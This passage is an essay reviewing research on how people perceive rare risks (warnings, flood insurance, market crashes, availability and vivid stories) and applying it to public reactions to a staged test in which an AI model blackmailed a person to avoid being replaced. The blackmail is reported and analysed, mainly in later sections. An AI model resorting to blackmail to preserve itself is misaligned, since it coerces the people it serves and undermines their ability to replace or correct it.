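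The model predicts that a warning will backfire at first if people would be unlikely to consider the behavior without it. It also predicts that if losses are rare, more people will choose the behavior as they gain experience, because those who try it usually do well. The first experiment, on warnings about risky clicks, supported both predictions. Two more experiments extended them to warnings about danger zones and misinformation.

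The initial backfire is less of a concern for people who use a chatbot every day, since they already know about it. It matters more for features they haven't tried, such as giving the chatbot access to their email. The growth with experience applies to regular users more directly, because they keep having good outcomes after reading the warning.

Repeating a description may also reassure people. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments by Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015) in which repeated summaries made people underweight rare events even more. This may be because each summary of a rare risk also reminds people that it is rare. Liang and colleagues similarly suggest that the description of the risks that stayed on the screen throughout their own experiments may have encouraged people to return to a dangerous area sooner after a disaster.

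Those experiments used a computer game that Ben Newell and colleagues had developed to study rare disasters. Participants, mostly students, chose 400 times which of three villages to live in. Residents earned 10 points a round in the safe village and about 15 in the two risky ones, where they lost hundreds of points if a disaster hit their house. In one risky village, disasters happened about once in 100 rounds and hit 90 percent of the houses. In the other, they happened about once in 10 rounds and hit 9 percent. Any one house therefore had a 0.9 percent chance of being hit each round in either village.

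Everyone knew these odds, but one group found out only whether a disaster had hit their own house. Another heard about every disaster in their own village, and a third heard about disasters in all the villages. In an article published by his Australian university, UNSW (2015), Newell reports that the third group took the most risks. He thinks the extra news reinforced the impression that nothing bad happens most of the time. In half of the rounds, the risky villages were worth 25 percent less on average than the safe one, so choosing them lowered people's expected return.

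The original finding came from two experiments with 60 people each, and it has not held up. In a registered replication, for which researchers commit to their methods before collecting data, Newell and three colleagues tested 242 people. According to Liang and colleagues, those who got news from all the villages did not take more risks than those who heard only about their own. The best-known example of risk information backfiring is therefore one of the least secure. It is weak evidence that people who follow every report of AI misbehavior would take more risks because they also learn how many days pass without a disaster.

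The effect of a warning may also change with time. In experiments with advertisements for products such as cigarettes and artificial sweeteners, people who saw a warning about side effects initially bought less than people who saw only the benefits. But they bought more when delivery was three months away, or when two weeks had passed since they saw the ad. A survey taken right after people read about a staged test could therefore poorly predict what they will do a month later.

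### Adding up a small risk over time

Newell recommends that officials emphasize how disasters accumulate, because people can misread "a one-in-100-year flood" as a promise of 99 dry years. Another way to do this is to state the chance of at least one disaster over a long period. If a house has a 1 percent chance of flooding each year, its chance of flooding at least once in 30 years is

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 0.26

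A 1 percent chance of a loss per round and a 26 percent chance over 30 rounds describe the same risk, but people respond to them differently. In one online experiment, researchers gave about 1,100 participants $95 and asked them in each of 15 rounds either to pay 45 cents or to take a 1 percent chance of losing $45. Only a few participants, picked at random, played for real money. Those who read the 30-round figure were about 12 percentage points more likely to pay in the first round than those who read the per-round figure. When the researchers presented the choice to another group as flood insurance, the difference was about 15 points.

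The advantage of the cumulative figure lasted through all 15 rounds of the first experiment, even as participants gained experience of their own. The share who paid fell by about one percentage point per round as long as no loss occurred. Royal (2016) found a related pattern in *Dynamics in Risk Taking with a Low-Probability Hazard*: people took more risk in repeated choices than in a single choice about an identical hazard. But the decline was about as steep whether participants had read the 1 percent or the 26 percent, and seeing a loss didn't remove the advantage either. We don't know whether it would last through 15 actual years without a flood.

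Cumulative risk is difficult to calculate for AI because the calculation requires a rate. At the invented rate of one blackmail attempt in twelve million tasks, someone who gave an assistant 10,000 tasks a year would have about a 1 in 120 chance of encountering an attempt over ten years. That sounds far more serious than one in twelve million, and it is a fair way to state the risk if the rate is right. But if the rate is a guess, the cumulative figure is also a guess, and readers may not realize it.

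### Warnings and repeated errors in AI assistants

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk about politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Just before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that companies or others can prompt chatbots to persuade, and that the chatbots' answers may be one-sided. Without the warning, attitudes moved about 8 points on a 100-point scale in the direction the chatbot argued. The warning reduced that movement by about 48 percent.

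Most of the participants had probably used chatbots before, so the result suggests that a warning can still affect people with some experience. But Orchinik and Rand didn't compare heavy users with new ones. They also gave the warning right before the conversation where people could act on it, while someone who reads about a blackmail test may not use an assistant until hours later. The warning made people more careful in that conversation but had no significant effect on their general trust in AI, which fell by less than one point out of 100, so a survey that only measured trust would have missed the effect.

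The other study, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), examines what people learn from using an assistant that is often wrong. The researchers asked people difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth conversation.

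When participants found out the correct answer after each conversation, they learned which assistants to trust. An assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, while one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time. Without this feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the one that had always been right. Participants generally started out trusting the AI, and their trust fell only when they saw evidence of its errors.

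A long record of apparently safe use may include failures the user never noticed. She would certainly notice a blackmail threat, but she might miss bad advice about her pension or a small change to a spreadsheet that nobody checks.

### What heavy users are likely to do with a report of a staged test

If the results of Barron and colleagues carry over, people who have used AI safely for a long time will change their behavior less after reading about the blackmail test than people who read about it when they start using AI. The button experiments measured only choices, so long-time users may still believe the report and support stricter testing. They would probably also become somewhat more cautious, as even people warned late in the experiments did.

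The main weakness of this comparison is that safe experience with AI provides real evidence about its risks. In the button experiments, the warning gave the exact odds, so 50 safe presses added almost no information. Reports of the blackmail test don't give the odds of blackmail in ordinary use, and a person's own record can help her estimate them. Suppose someone has used an assistant for 1,000 sessions without any harm that she would have noticed. If it caused such harm in 1 session out of 100, the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 23,000, so she can safely reject a rate that high. As with the gambles, though, a clean record can't rule out a much rarer harm.

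Her record also applies only to the kind of use it came from. A year of asking a chatbot for recipes is little evidence of what a newer model would do with access to her company's email, which is much closer to the situation in the test. She is probably right to ignore the report when she asks for another recipe, but her experience is a poor reason to ignore it when she decides whether to grant that access.

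A survey that finds heavy users less worried than new ones doesn't show whether the difference comes from good reasoning or habit. It also doesn't show whether using AI made the heavy users calm or whether calm people use it more. In a better test, researchers would recruit people who have never used an assistant and randomly assign them to read the report either before their first session or after their fiftieth. Everyone would have 50 sessions after reading it, and the researchers would compare how much access to their email and files the two groups allowed the assistant during those sessions. The assistant would have to show everyone the same results, as the buttons did in the second study, because otherwise people who read the report early might use the assistant less and learn less about it.

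## What does living through a harm change, and for how long?

Barron and colleagues excluded the four people who hit the $15 loss in their first button experiment because the study was about safe experience, so its results don't show what people do after such a loss. Someone who goes years without experiencing a rare harm can become careless about it, then become more careful than the odds justify after it happens once.

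### How one habit can produce both neglect and alarm

Both reactions can come from judging a risk by recent experience. Suppose a harm happens on 1 percent of occasions, and a person goes by only her last 20. The chance that those 20 include no harm is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

So 82 percent of the time she acts as if the harm never happens. Just after it happens, it makes up one of her last 20 occasions, or 5 percent, and she acts as if it were five times as common as its true rate of 1 percent. After 20 more occasions without harm, it has dropped out of her sample and she again acts as if it never happens. Real people are less regular than this, and the recency effect in the gambling experiments was inconsistent. But the example shows that reliance on a small, recent sample can explain neglect, alarm and the fading of alarm.

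Memory can have the opposite effect, because people may remember an extreme outcome long after they have forgotten ordinary ones. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, had 24 students choose 100 times between losing 3 points for sure and a 15 percent chance of losing 20. In the second half, the students also estimated the chance that the large loss would occur next. Their average estimate was 27 percent, although the loss had occurred in only about 16 percent of rounds so far. Yet they chose the risky option 80 percent of the time.

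In another of their experiments, the rare outcome was a prize of 18 points, and people overestimated its probability too, putting it at 21 percent instead of 15. The effect therefore doesn't seem to require the pain of losing. The rare outcome was also the largest in both experiments, so we can't tell whether it stood out because it was rare or because it was extreme. Errors in guessing may also explain part of the result, since a wrong guess about a 15 percent chance has more room to be too high than too low.

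A bad impression can also last because the person stops collecting evidence. Denrell and March called this the hot stove effect in 2001. Someone who burns her hand on a stove stays away from it, so she never finds out how often it is cold.

Suppose 100 offices try an AI assistant that makes an expensive mistake in one month out of ten. After the first month, about ten offices have had a mistake, and they all drop the assistant. They never see the good months that would have corrected their impression. The other 90 keep it, and any that thought it flawless will probably learn otherwise within a year or two. Opinions that are too unfavorable therefore tend to last longer than opinions that are too favorable.

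How long a reaction lasts should therefore depend on whether people still see evidence about the risk after they act to protect themselves. A homeowner sees each year pass without a flood whether or not she has flood insurance, so her alarm can wear off. An office that has stopped using its AI assistant no longer sees how the assistant would have performed, so the office could stay wary for much longer.

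### Seven experiments with simulated disasters

Researchers can use the village game from the warning experiments to see what people do right after a disaster. Liang and colleagues pooled seven experiments with 841 students. Disaster hit 681 of those students' own houses at least once. In the next round, 70 percent of those 681 moved to another house, even though they lost points for moving. One round later, only 25 percent moved.

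Most of these moves did not make the students any safer. About 27 percent of the students went to the safe village, and about as many paid to move to another house in the same village, where the risk was the same. The rest of the movers went to the other risky village, which was just as dangerous. Liang and colleagues suggest that some people were looking for patterns in the disasters to guess where the next one would strike.

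The size of the disaster made a large difference to whether students left. After their first disaster, 52 percent left the village where disasters were rare and large, compared with 28 percent in the village where they were frequent and small. Students in both villages had lost about the same number of points and faced the same risk if they stayed. Those who stayed after a large disaster also took longer to decide than those who stayed after a small one.

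This suggests that an AI failure that hits 10,000 people on one day would change behavior more than 10,000 separate failures over a year, even among people who lost the same amount.

The students could see the odds on the screen throughout, so they learned nothing new about the risk from a disaster. Their reaction is therefore hard to defend as learning, and this may also be why it wore off so fast. Of the 261 students hit by three or more disasters, only 18 percent went to the safe village after the first and 21 percent after the last. Anyone who went there after an earlier disaster must have left again, because disasters never struck the safe village.

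### People who take risks get hurt more often

Across the seven experiments, students who had suffered more disasters also lived in the risky villages more often, with a correlation of 0.52. The more likely explanation is that living in a risky village exposes people to disasters, not that disasters make people bolder.

The same problem would affect any survey that compares victims of AI failures with everyone else. A firm that lets an AI system pay its invoices is more likely to lose money to it than a firm that only uses it to draft letters. The first firm probably trusted AI more to begin with, and may still trust it more after the loss. If so, victims would appear less worried than other people in the survey, even if the loss had made each of them more worried.

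Researchers can get around this by assigning the harm at random, which limits them to small stakes, or by finding a real harm whose timing is unrelated to the people it affects.

### Belief and caution after an attack

Whether a harm seems to make people more or less cautious can depend on whether researchers measure their predictions or their choices. In the experiment with the 20-point loss, students put the chance of another loss at 18 percent right after a loss and at 28 percent otherwise. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an outcome is less likely because it has just occurred. Yet they pressed the risky button slightly less often after a loss, 74 percent of the time instead of 81. The difference in button presses could be due to chance, but Barron and Yechiam found the same pattern with 40 more students, and both differences were statistically significant in that group.

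Barron and Yechiam then looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. Between September 2000 and August 2002, suicide bombers attacked in Israel on 71 of 700 days. In the summer of 2002, the researchers asked 85 Israeli students to think back over this period and give ratings from 1 to 5. A random half rated how cautious they were on different kinds of days, and the other half rated the chance of an attack.

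| | Day after no attack | Day after a fatal attack |
|---|---|---|
| How cautious they were | 2.58 | 3.56 |
| How likely an attack seemed | 3.52 | 2.21 |

So the students remembered being more careful at the times when their classmates thought an attack was less likely. Their caution fitted the facts better than their classmates' estimates did, because an attack was almost twice as likely the day after an attack as the day after a quiet day, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

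No student in the study answered both questions, and all of them described their caution from memory, so nobody knows whether they actually avoided buses or cafés. People may also stay at home after a bombing because they are grieving or their parents beg them to, whatever they think of the odds. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on a single survey question. After a serious AI incident, people could disconnect their assistants while rating a repeat as less likely.

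### Flood insurance rises after a flood and falls back

Insurance records let researchers study what people did without asking them. In the United States, ordinary home insurance doesn't cover floods, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy at rates the federal government sets. Those rates don't go up when a house floods, so price increases don't complicate comparisons of how many people buy insurance before and after a flood.

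Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared the number of flood insurance policies per person in each community before and after large floods between 1990 and 2007. He argues that, although some places flood more than others, the year in which a given place floods is close to random. In support of this, the number of policies per person was flat in the years before a flood. It rose 8 percent in the year of the flood and was up 9 percent by the year after, so a town with 100 policies would have gone to 109. The increase shrank steadily and was no longer detectable after nine years. Towns that flooded again went through the same rise and fall.

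Is this an overreaction, or were people learning? Gallagher used a standard formula for how someone should estimate the yearly chance of a flood:

expected chance = (S + α) / (t + α + β)

Here S is the number of floods in t years of records, and α and β describe what the person believed before seeing any records. Suppose a homeowner's starting belief counts as much as ten years of records with one flood, so α is 1 and β is 9. Her town has flooded 5 times in 50 years, so she estimates the chance of a flood in a given year at (5 + 1) / (50 + 10), or 10 percent. Because she knows the whole history, a flood the next year would raise her estimate only to 7/61, or about 11.5 percent.

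Now suppose she counts only the last five years, all of them dry. Her estimate is 1/15, or about 7 percent. A flood doubles it to 2/15, or about 13 percent, and after five more dry years it returns to about 7 percent.

The insurance records look much more like the second homeowner. When Gallagher fitted models to the data, those that used the full flood history predicted too small a rise in insurance after a flood and too slow a fall. The models that fit best gave older floods less weight. People moving between towns could also explain this pattern, even if nobody forgot a flood. About 5.5 percent of residents arrive each year, so a town slowly fills with people who were living elsewhere when it flooded. A model in which these newcomers ignore earlier floods could often match the data too. As this would predict, insurance fell back faster in growing towns than in shrinking ones.

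A government rule may explain more of the pattern than either memory or moving. Kousky (2016), in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?*, points out that people who accept federal disaster aid have to keep flood insurance. Petkov and Ortega (2024) report in *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery* that Kousky found the number of flood policies rose by 7 to 14 percent in the year after a major storm, and that the increase disappeared after three years. The insurance requirement also lasts three years, and Kousky attributes most of the temporary increase to it.

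Petkov and Ortega studied New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. They compared the official flood zone, where the yearly chance of flooding is at least 1 percent, with the area just outside it. Sandy flooded about 30 percent of the buildings within 250 meters of the zone, not counting apartment buildings. The rise in insurance vanished after three years inside the zone, as Kousky's account predicts, but lasted a decade or more just outside it.

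The most likely reason is that the two groups learned different things. People inside the zone could already see from the official maps that they were at risk, while many people outside had probably thought they were safe until the storm. Price may also have contributed, since insurance was cheap outside the zone and some people inside may have dropped policies they couldn't afford. This was only one storm in one city, but the result counts against the idea that reactions to a disaster always fade. It suggests that they last when the disaster corrects a mistaken belief about risk and staying protected costs little.

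### Neighbors and people who only saw the news

Far more people will probably hear about a serious AI failure than suffer one. Gallagher's flood data allow a rough comparison of these two groups, because American television stations serve fixed areas that often extend far beyond a flood. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, flood insurance take-up rose by about 3 percent, a third as much as in the flooded communities. The increase lasted about six years.

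Within a television market, distance from a flood made no difference to how communities reacted, even across hundreds of miles. Communities close to a flood but in a different market reacted little, except those in the nearest county. Stations in flooded markets ran more than three times as many stories about floods as stations elsewhere, so television news is a plausible cause of the reaction.

The people who reacted to the news don't seem to have considered how relevant it was to them. They responded no more strongly when the flood hit the county whose flood history most resembled their own county's. Similarly, someone who hears that an AI system emptied a company's bank account might become warier of a chatbot that has no access to money.

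The ratio of one to three is only a rough guide to the psychological difference between victims and viewers, which could be larger or smaller. It could be larger because the insurance records cover whole communities, including the many houses in a flooded town that stay dry, so people whose homes flooded may have reacted far more strongly than the 9 percent average. It could be smaller because the aid rule pushed up insurance in flooded places but can't easily explain a rise in places that needed no aid.

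A reaction can also spread through friendships. An article in Insurance Journal (2024) describes a study that used Facebook friendships to measure how closely counties were connected to flooded areas. By the study's rough estimate, Hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017 added 250,000 flood insurance policies in flooded areas over three years and 81,000 in areas that hadn't flooded.

Experiments also find that direct harm has the larger effect. When a disaster in the village game hit the students' own house, the share who moved rose by about 50 percentage points, compared with 8 to 14 points when it hit only their neighbors. In an insurance experiment by Royal, people gave more weight to disasters that cut their own earnings than to disasters that didn't.

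A disaster in a different village had no such effect on the students, while news of a distant flood did lead homeowners to buy insurance. One possible reason is that the students had been given the odds, so a distant disaster gave them no new information. Most homeowners don't have the odds in mind, so they can learn of the danger from a news report or be reminded of it. People who read about an AI failure are more like the homeowners, because they haven't been given the odds either.

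### Investors who lived through a crash

Financial crashes seem to affect people for much longer than floods. Malmendier and Nagel used American surveys from 1964 to 2004 to compare households that had lived through good and bad stock markets. Gorman (2009), in *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking*, summarizes their results. They calculated a weighted average of stock returns over the lifetimes of each household's members, estimating the weights from the data. Households at the 90th percentile of this average were about 10.6 percentage points more likely to own stocks than those at the 10th, a large difference given that only 28.5 percent of the population owned any. Recent returns mattered more, but the effect of early ones faded "only very slowly".

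These households' experience is measured by how the market did while they were alive, whether or not they lost money. A child of the 1930s therefore counts as having lived through the crash even if her parents never owned a share. She may have learned her caution from their stories, or from seeing neighbors lose their jobs. People who grew up in the 1930s also differ from later generations in many other ways, and a survey can't rule out all of those differences as explanations.

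An experiment can isolate the effect of living through a harm, though the setting is less realistic. Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig (2016), in *Description and experience*, gave 200 people an imaginary 100 euros to divide between cash and a stock fund, month by month. The fund followed real Spanish share prices from 1999 to 2013, with the dates disguised. One group invested from the start and lived through a crash in which prices fell by 57 percent. Another began after the crash and didn't know about it. Two more groups began much later and saw earlier prices only on a graph, which included the crash for one group and left it out for the other. The researchers compared how much each group held in stocks over the last 73 months.

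People who saw the graph of the crash held 37.1 percent in stocks, almost the same as the 38.1 percent held by those who didn't. Among people who had been investing all along, those who had lived through the crash held 22.4 percent, compared with 26.9 percent for those who started after it.

That 4.5-point gap is uncertain, because the margin of error runs from 11 points lower to almost 2 points higher. The crash also left people with less money, which could itself have made them cautious. A later experiment gave the newcomers the same starting wealth as earlier participants and found a gap of 5.1 points, but it reused the original crash group, so the two results aren't independent. Separate support comes from *Does Experiencing a Crash Make All the Difference? (2018)*, in which people who experienced a crash held on average 6 percent less of their assets in stocks.

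Lejarraga and colleagues got their clearest result when they inverted the prices, turning the crash into a boom. People who had lived through the boom held 24.8 percent in stocks, compared with 16.2 percent for those who had missed it, and this time the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. As before, seeing the boom on a graph made little difference.

If charts of past AI failures affect people the way these graphs did, publishing incident counts may do little to change how people use AI. But the participants who saw a graph also had 73 months of their own results to go by, and nearly everyone reacted strongly to the latest price changes. A graph also doesn't show the people who lost their savings, while the television reports that led homeowners to buy insurance could show flooded streets and the families who lived there.

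## Do vivid and easily recalled events seem more likely?

Homeowners who saw a distant flood on television may have bought insurance because they remembered the pictures when they thought about the risk. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) gave the name "availability heuristic" to estimating how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It is usually a good rule of thumb, because common things are generally easier to remember than rare ones. It goes wrong when something other than frequency, such as fame or news coverage, makes an example memorable.

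### Famous names and the letter K

In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman played people a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. Some lists contained 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others contained 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Afterwards, 99 participants judged whether they had heard more men or more women. Eighty wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

Another 86 participants wrote down as many names as they could. On average they recalled 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. The famous names were therefore 49 percent of the list, but their share of the names people remembered was

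12.3 / (12.3 + 8.4) ≈ 59 percent

The researchers also asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, according to the word count they used. But 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, presumably because words that start with K are easier to think of than words like "ask". FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful 2016 repeat of this test with about 2,900 participants.

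### How much people recall and how easy it feels

These experiments don't show how people made their judgments. Someone who heard the famous names might have noticed that the women's names came to mind easily. Or she might have counted the names she could remember and found more women, paying no attention to how easily they came to mind. The second explanation is less interesting, since it means only that people judge from what they remember.

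In *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (1990; journal version 1991), Schwarz, Bless and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other. They asked 40 students to describe either six or 12 examples of their own behavior, assertive for about half of the students and unassertive for the rest. Most people can think of eight or nine examples, so six is easy and 12 is hard. Students who described 12 assertive examples should think themselves more assertive than those who described six if people judge by the number of examples, but less assertive if people judge by how easy the task felt.

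The students who listed six assertive examples rated their assertiveness at 6.3 out of 10, and those who listed 12 rated it at 5.2. The ratings went the other way among those who listed unassertive examples, with 5.2 after six examples and 6.2 after 12. The pattern narrowly missed statistical significance but appeared again among 158 students.

In a third experiment, students listened to meditation music while they wrote, and the researchers told them that the music made certain memories easier to recall. When students could attribute how easy or hard the task felt to the music, the pattern reversed. Those who wrote six examples of assertive behavior rated themselves at 3.9 out of 9, and those who wrote 12 rated themselves at 4.8. They seem to have ignored the feeling of ease once they had another explanation for it.

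*Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) combined 263 later studies and found an average correlation of 0.25 in experiments like the original. If we picked one person at random from the group that listed few examples and one from the group that listed many, their ratings would differ in the direction expected if people judge by ease about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. The paper found signs that journals had published successful studies more often than failures, and correcting for this lowered the figure to about 60 percent. People's ratings of how easy the task felt accounted for only a third to a half of the effect.

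Even the corrected figure may be much too high. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reanalyzed the same data and gave larger studies more weight, which reduced the average effect to almost nothing. Of the 128 published tests in a new collection, 83 percent had significant results. Replication Index estimates that only about 8 percent would have been significant if researchers had published every test they ran.

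The largest direct tests also found no ease-of-recall effect. Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues (2019), in *Moderation of classic social psychological effects by demographics*, tested for seven well-known effects in representative samples of American adults and found all of them except ease of recall. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021), in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, repeated the assertiveness experiment with 661 people and found no effect on their ratings. In three of their four studies, including some about eyewitnesses, people found the longer task harder, but this didn't change their conclusions.

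I would trust two large tests over the average of many small ones, and I think anyone applying this work to AI should too.

Still, most people have settled views about how assertive they are. Replication Index notes that some of the stronger results come from judgments people have thought about less, such as how expensive a store is. People have probably also thought less about how likely an AI system is to blackmail someone.

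*Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* describes one study that did concern risk, in which Rothman and Schwarz asked people to recall three or eight habits that raised their own risk of heart disease. Among people with no family history of the disease, those who had to recall eight felt less vulnerable. If that is right, a campaigner who asks people to think of ten ways an AI could harm them might leave them calmer than one who asks for two. But the study belongs to the same doubtful literature and would need a large replication before anyone based a campaign on it.

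The findings on famous names and the letter K are more secure, because they depend only on people judging from the examples they can remember. It therefore matters where those examples come from.

### Judged causes of death

In 1978, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked Americans how many people die each year from each of 41 causes. According to Read the Sequences' *Availability*, participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. The researchers concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes of death, such as homicide and tornadoes, and underestimate less dramatic ones, such as diabetes and stroke.

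The researchers suspected that news coverage affected how likely different causes of death seemed. Homicide killed 23 percent fewer people than suicide, but the local newspaper they analyzed reported homicides 9.6 times as often and gave them 15 times as much space. Textbooks have used the study ever since to illustrate the availability heuristic.

The researchers never ran a statistical test of the difference between dramatic and quiet causes, however. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, ran one on their data and on two later data sets, from Germany and Switzerland. He ranked the causes from rarest to most common and gave each a relative rank:

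relative rank = (r − 1) / (N − 1)

Here r is the cause's place in the ranking and N is the number of causes. Suppose a cause is the fifth rarest of 41, which gives it a relative rank of 4/40, or 0.10. If it has the 33rd-lowest news coverage, its relative rank there is 32/40, or 0.80, which is 0.70 higher than its rank by frequency. Pachur did the same calculation with people's estimates in place of news coverage.

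In all three countries, the media ranked dramatic causes too high and quiet ones too low. People's estimates reliably showed that pattern only in the original American data. When Pachur combined the data sets, the evidence favored no difference in how far people misjudged dramatic and quiet causes.

People's estimates may still have been inaccurate, because an analysis of ranks only tests whether they got the order right. Someone who thinks that tornadoes kill 10,000 Americans a year and heart disease 20,000 has the order right but both numbers badly wrong. The samples were also small, with 45 to 85 people each. Still, the evidence for the popular claim that people fear whatever is on the evening news is much weaker than its fame suggests.

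### People they know, the news or their feelings

*Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) tested four mechanisms people might use to judge how common a risk is, by asking them which of two risks kills more people each year. Two of the mechanisms fit the answers about equally well. In one, people compare how many cases of each risk they can recall. In the other, they have a rough sense of the true frequencies, but their estimates are too close to the middle, so they overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones.

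The second mechanism could produce part of the 1978 result even without newspaper coverage. Tornadoes and botulism are rare as well as dramatic, so people would overestimate them anyway.

Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, compared recall with feelings such as dread as predictors of how people judge risks. They asked students how often various causes kill, how risky each one seemed and how much it was worth spending to prevent a death from it. The number of cases students could recall among people they knew predicted their answers best, and cases from the media added little. Feelings mattered more for answers about risk and spending than for those about frequency. The study also found evidence that some people combined recall and feeling.

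A person can therefore dread a cause of death without thinking it common, and the same may be true of AI blackmail.

If people judge AI risks by what has happened to people they know, reports of the blackmail test should barely change their estimates, since hardly anyone knows someone an AI system has blackmailed. But news of distant floods did lead homeowners to buy insurance. They may have acted out of worry, without thinking floods were any more common than before. Or they may have relied on the news because they knew nobody whose house had flooded. Most adults have known several people who died of cancer or heart disease, so they rely less on the news to judge those risks. With AI blackmail, a news report may be the only example a person has.

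### Does vivid detail persuade people?

An account's vividness depends on how concrete it is, how much feeling it arouses and how easily a reader can picture it. A vivid account may be easier to remember, which would make it more available later. It might also convince people as they read it, whether or not they remember it afterwards.

In 1980 Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett gave people a colorful description of a woman who had spent many years on welfare. They told some readers that such long stays were typical and others that they were very unusual. Both groups judged welfare recipients in general more harshly than people who hadn't read about her, and knowing that her case was unusual made little difference. The researchers found much the same with a videotaped interview of a prison guard who came across as either humane or brutal.

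Anthropic explained that the blackmail test used a narrowly designed scenario, which amounts to saying that the case was unusual. Despite this disclaimer, readers may still generalize from the test to everyday AI use.

But the experiment doesn't show that vividness was responsible, because it didn't test a dull account of the same woman, which might have worked just as well. Taylor and Thompson's 1982 review covered experiments that did make this kind of comparison, for example between concrete and abstract wording or between messages with and without pictures. Most found no difference in people's judgments. Case histories did tend to influence judgments more than statistics, but the two differ in many ways besides vividness.

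Later experiments suggest that the effect is hard to find because it may depend on which part of the message is vivid. In 1993 Frey and Eagly found that vivid wording could make a message less persuasive when people weren't paying close attention, apparently because the colorful parts distracted them from the argument. Guadagno, Rhoads and Sagarin reported in 2011 that vividness made messages more persuasive when only the central point was vivid and the arguments were strong. A 2016 meta-analysis by Blondé and Girandola found that vivid messages were more persuasive on average, so the effect may be real.

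The affair is the most colorful part of the blackmail story. The facts a reader needs to judge the risk, such as how few options the model had, are duller, so someone who skims the story may remember only the affair.

### Stories against statistics

The first meta-analysis to compare stories with statistical evidence, by Allen and Preiss in 1997, found that statistics were slightly more persuasive, contrary to common belief. The correlation was about 0.10 across about 15 comparisons, which means a random reader of the statistics would be more persuaded than a random reader of the story about 56 percent of the time.

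The answer also depends on what researchers measure. In 2015, Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. In 2020, Freling and colleagues found that stories were more persuasive when people were emotionally involved, as when a threat was severe, concerned their health or affected them personally. Statistics did better when people were less involved or were deciding for someone else.

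These results suggest that a story about AI blackmail would most influence readers who can imagine it happening to them, such as a man who is hiding an affair and has an AI assistant connected to his inbox. For someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals, a good statistic would probably have more influence than the story.

But reports of the blackmail test give readers both a story and a statistic, and the 84 percent figure makes the story look more alarming. Nobody knows the rate of blackmail in ordinary use, which would put the story in proportion. Research that sets a frightening story against a reassuring number therefore has little bearing on this case.

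### A plot that readers already know

The blackmail test has the elements of a good story. The model has a motive, because a new system is about to replace it, and it has a secret to use against a victim with a great deal to lose. Many readers will also have seen similar stories, such as the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL kills members of the crew who plan to disconnect it.

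Tversky and Kahneman suggested how a story like this could make an event seem more likely. When an event seems unique, people can't count past cases, so they try to imagine how it might happen. If they find a convincing path from the present to the event, it seems probable. Tversky and Kahneman had no data on this, but they thought many readers would have noticed it after seeing a film in which an accident starts a nuclear war.

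Tversky and Kahneman found experimental support for a related idea in 1983. They asked one group of forecasters for the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations with the United States, and another group for the probability of a break in relations for any reason. The first group gave the higher probability, even though an invasion was only one of the ways a break could happen. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine.

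Each detail that makes the blackmail story more convincing also makes it less probable. Suppose, for illustration, that an office assistant has a 5 percent chance of coming across a damaging secret, and that in 1 percent of those cases it also learns that the person concerned is about to replace it. If it then resorted to blackmail 84 percent of the time, the chance of the whole sequence would be

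0.05 × 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.00042

That is about 1 in 2,400, but a reader who has just followed the plot may feel that each step leads naturally to the next.

Tversky and Kahneman also thought that once people have imagined one way for events to unfold, they find it harder to think of others. A manager who worries that her AI assistant will blackmail her might take away its access to her personal email but never check the figures it puts in her spreadsheets. Imagining blackmail would have raised her estimate of that risk and might have lowered her estimate of a more ordinary one.

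The same familiarity could instead make people dismiss the test. In the music experiment, students stopped relying on how easy recall felt when they could attribute that ease to the music. A reader who can easily picture a scheming computer has a just as obvious explanation in the films she has seen, and may decide that the ease is no evidence about real AI systems. The music experiment supports this only weakly, because the effect it builds on has replicated badly. Pachur's results support it somewhat better, since his participants seem to have considered where their examples came from and relied little on those from the media.

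People can even overcorrect for how easily something comes to mind. In 2004 Oppenheimer found that Americans judged famous surnames such as Bush to be rarer than other surnames that were no more common. They apparently knew that fame made those names easy to recall, and overcompensated. Someone who reads about simulated AI blackmail and thinks "that's just HAL again" might similarly judge it less likely than she would a duller kind of misconduct, such as falsifying an expense report.

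She would be wrong to dismiss the result because of the resemblance. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that the model was behaving as AIs do in stories, films and novels help explain why a real model wrote a threat. But that explanation is also a reason to doubt that the model would write one in an office where events don't resemble a story.

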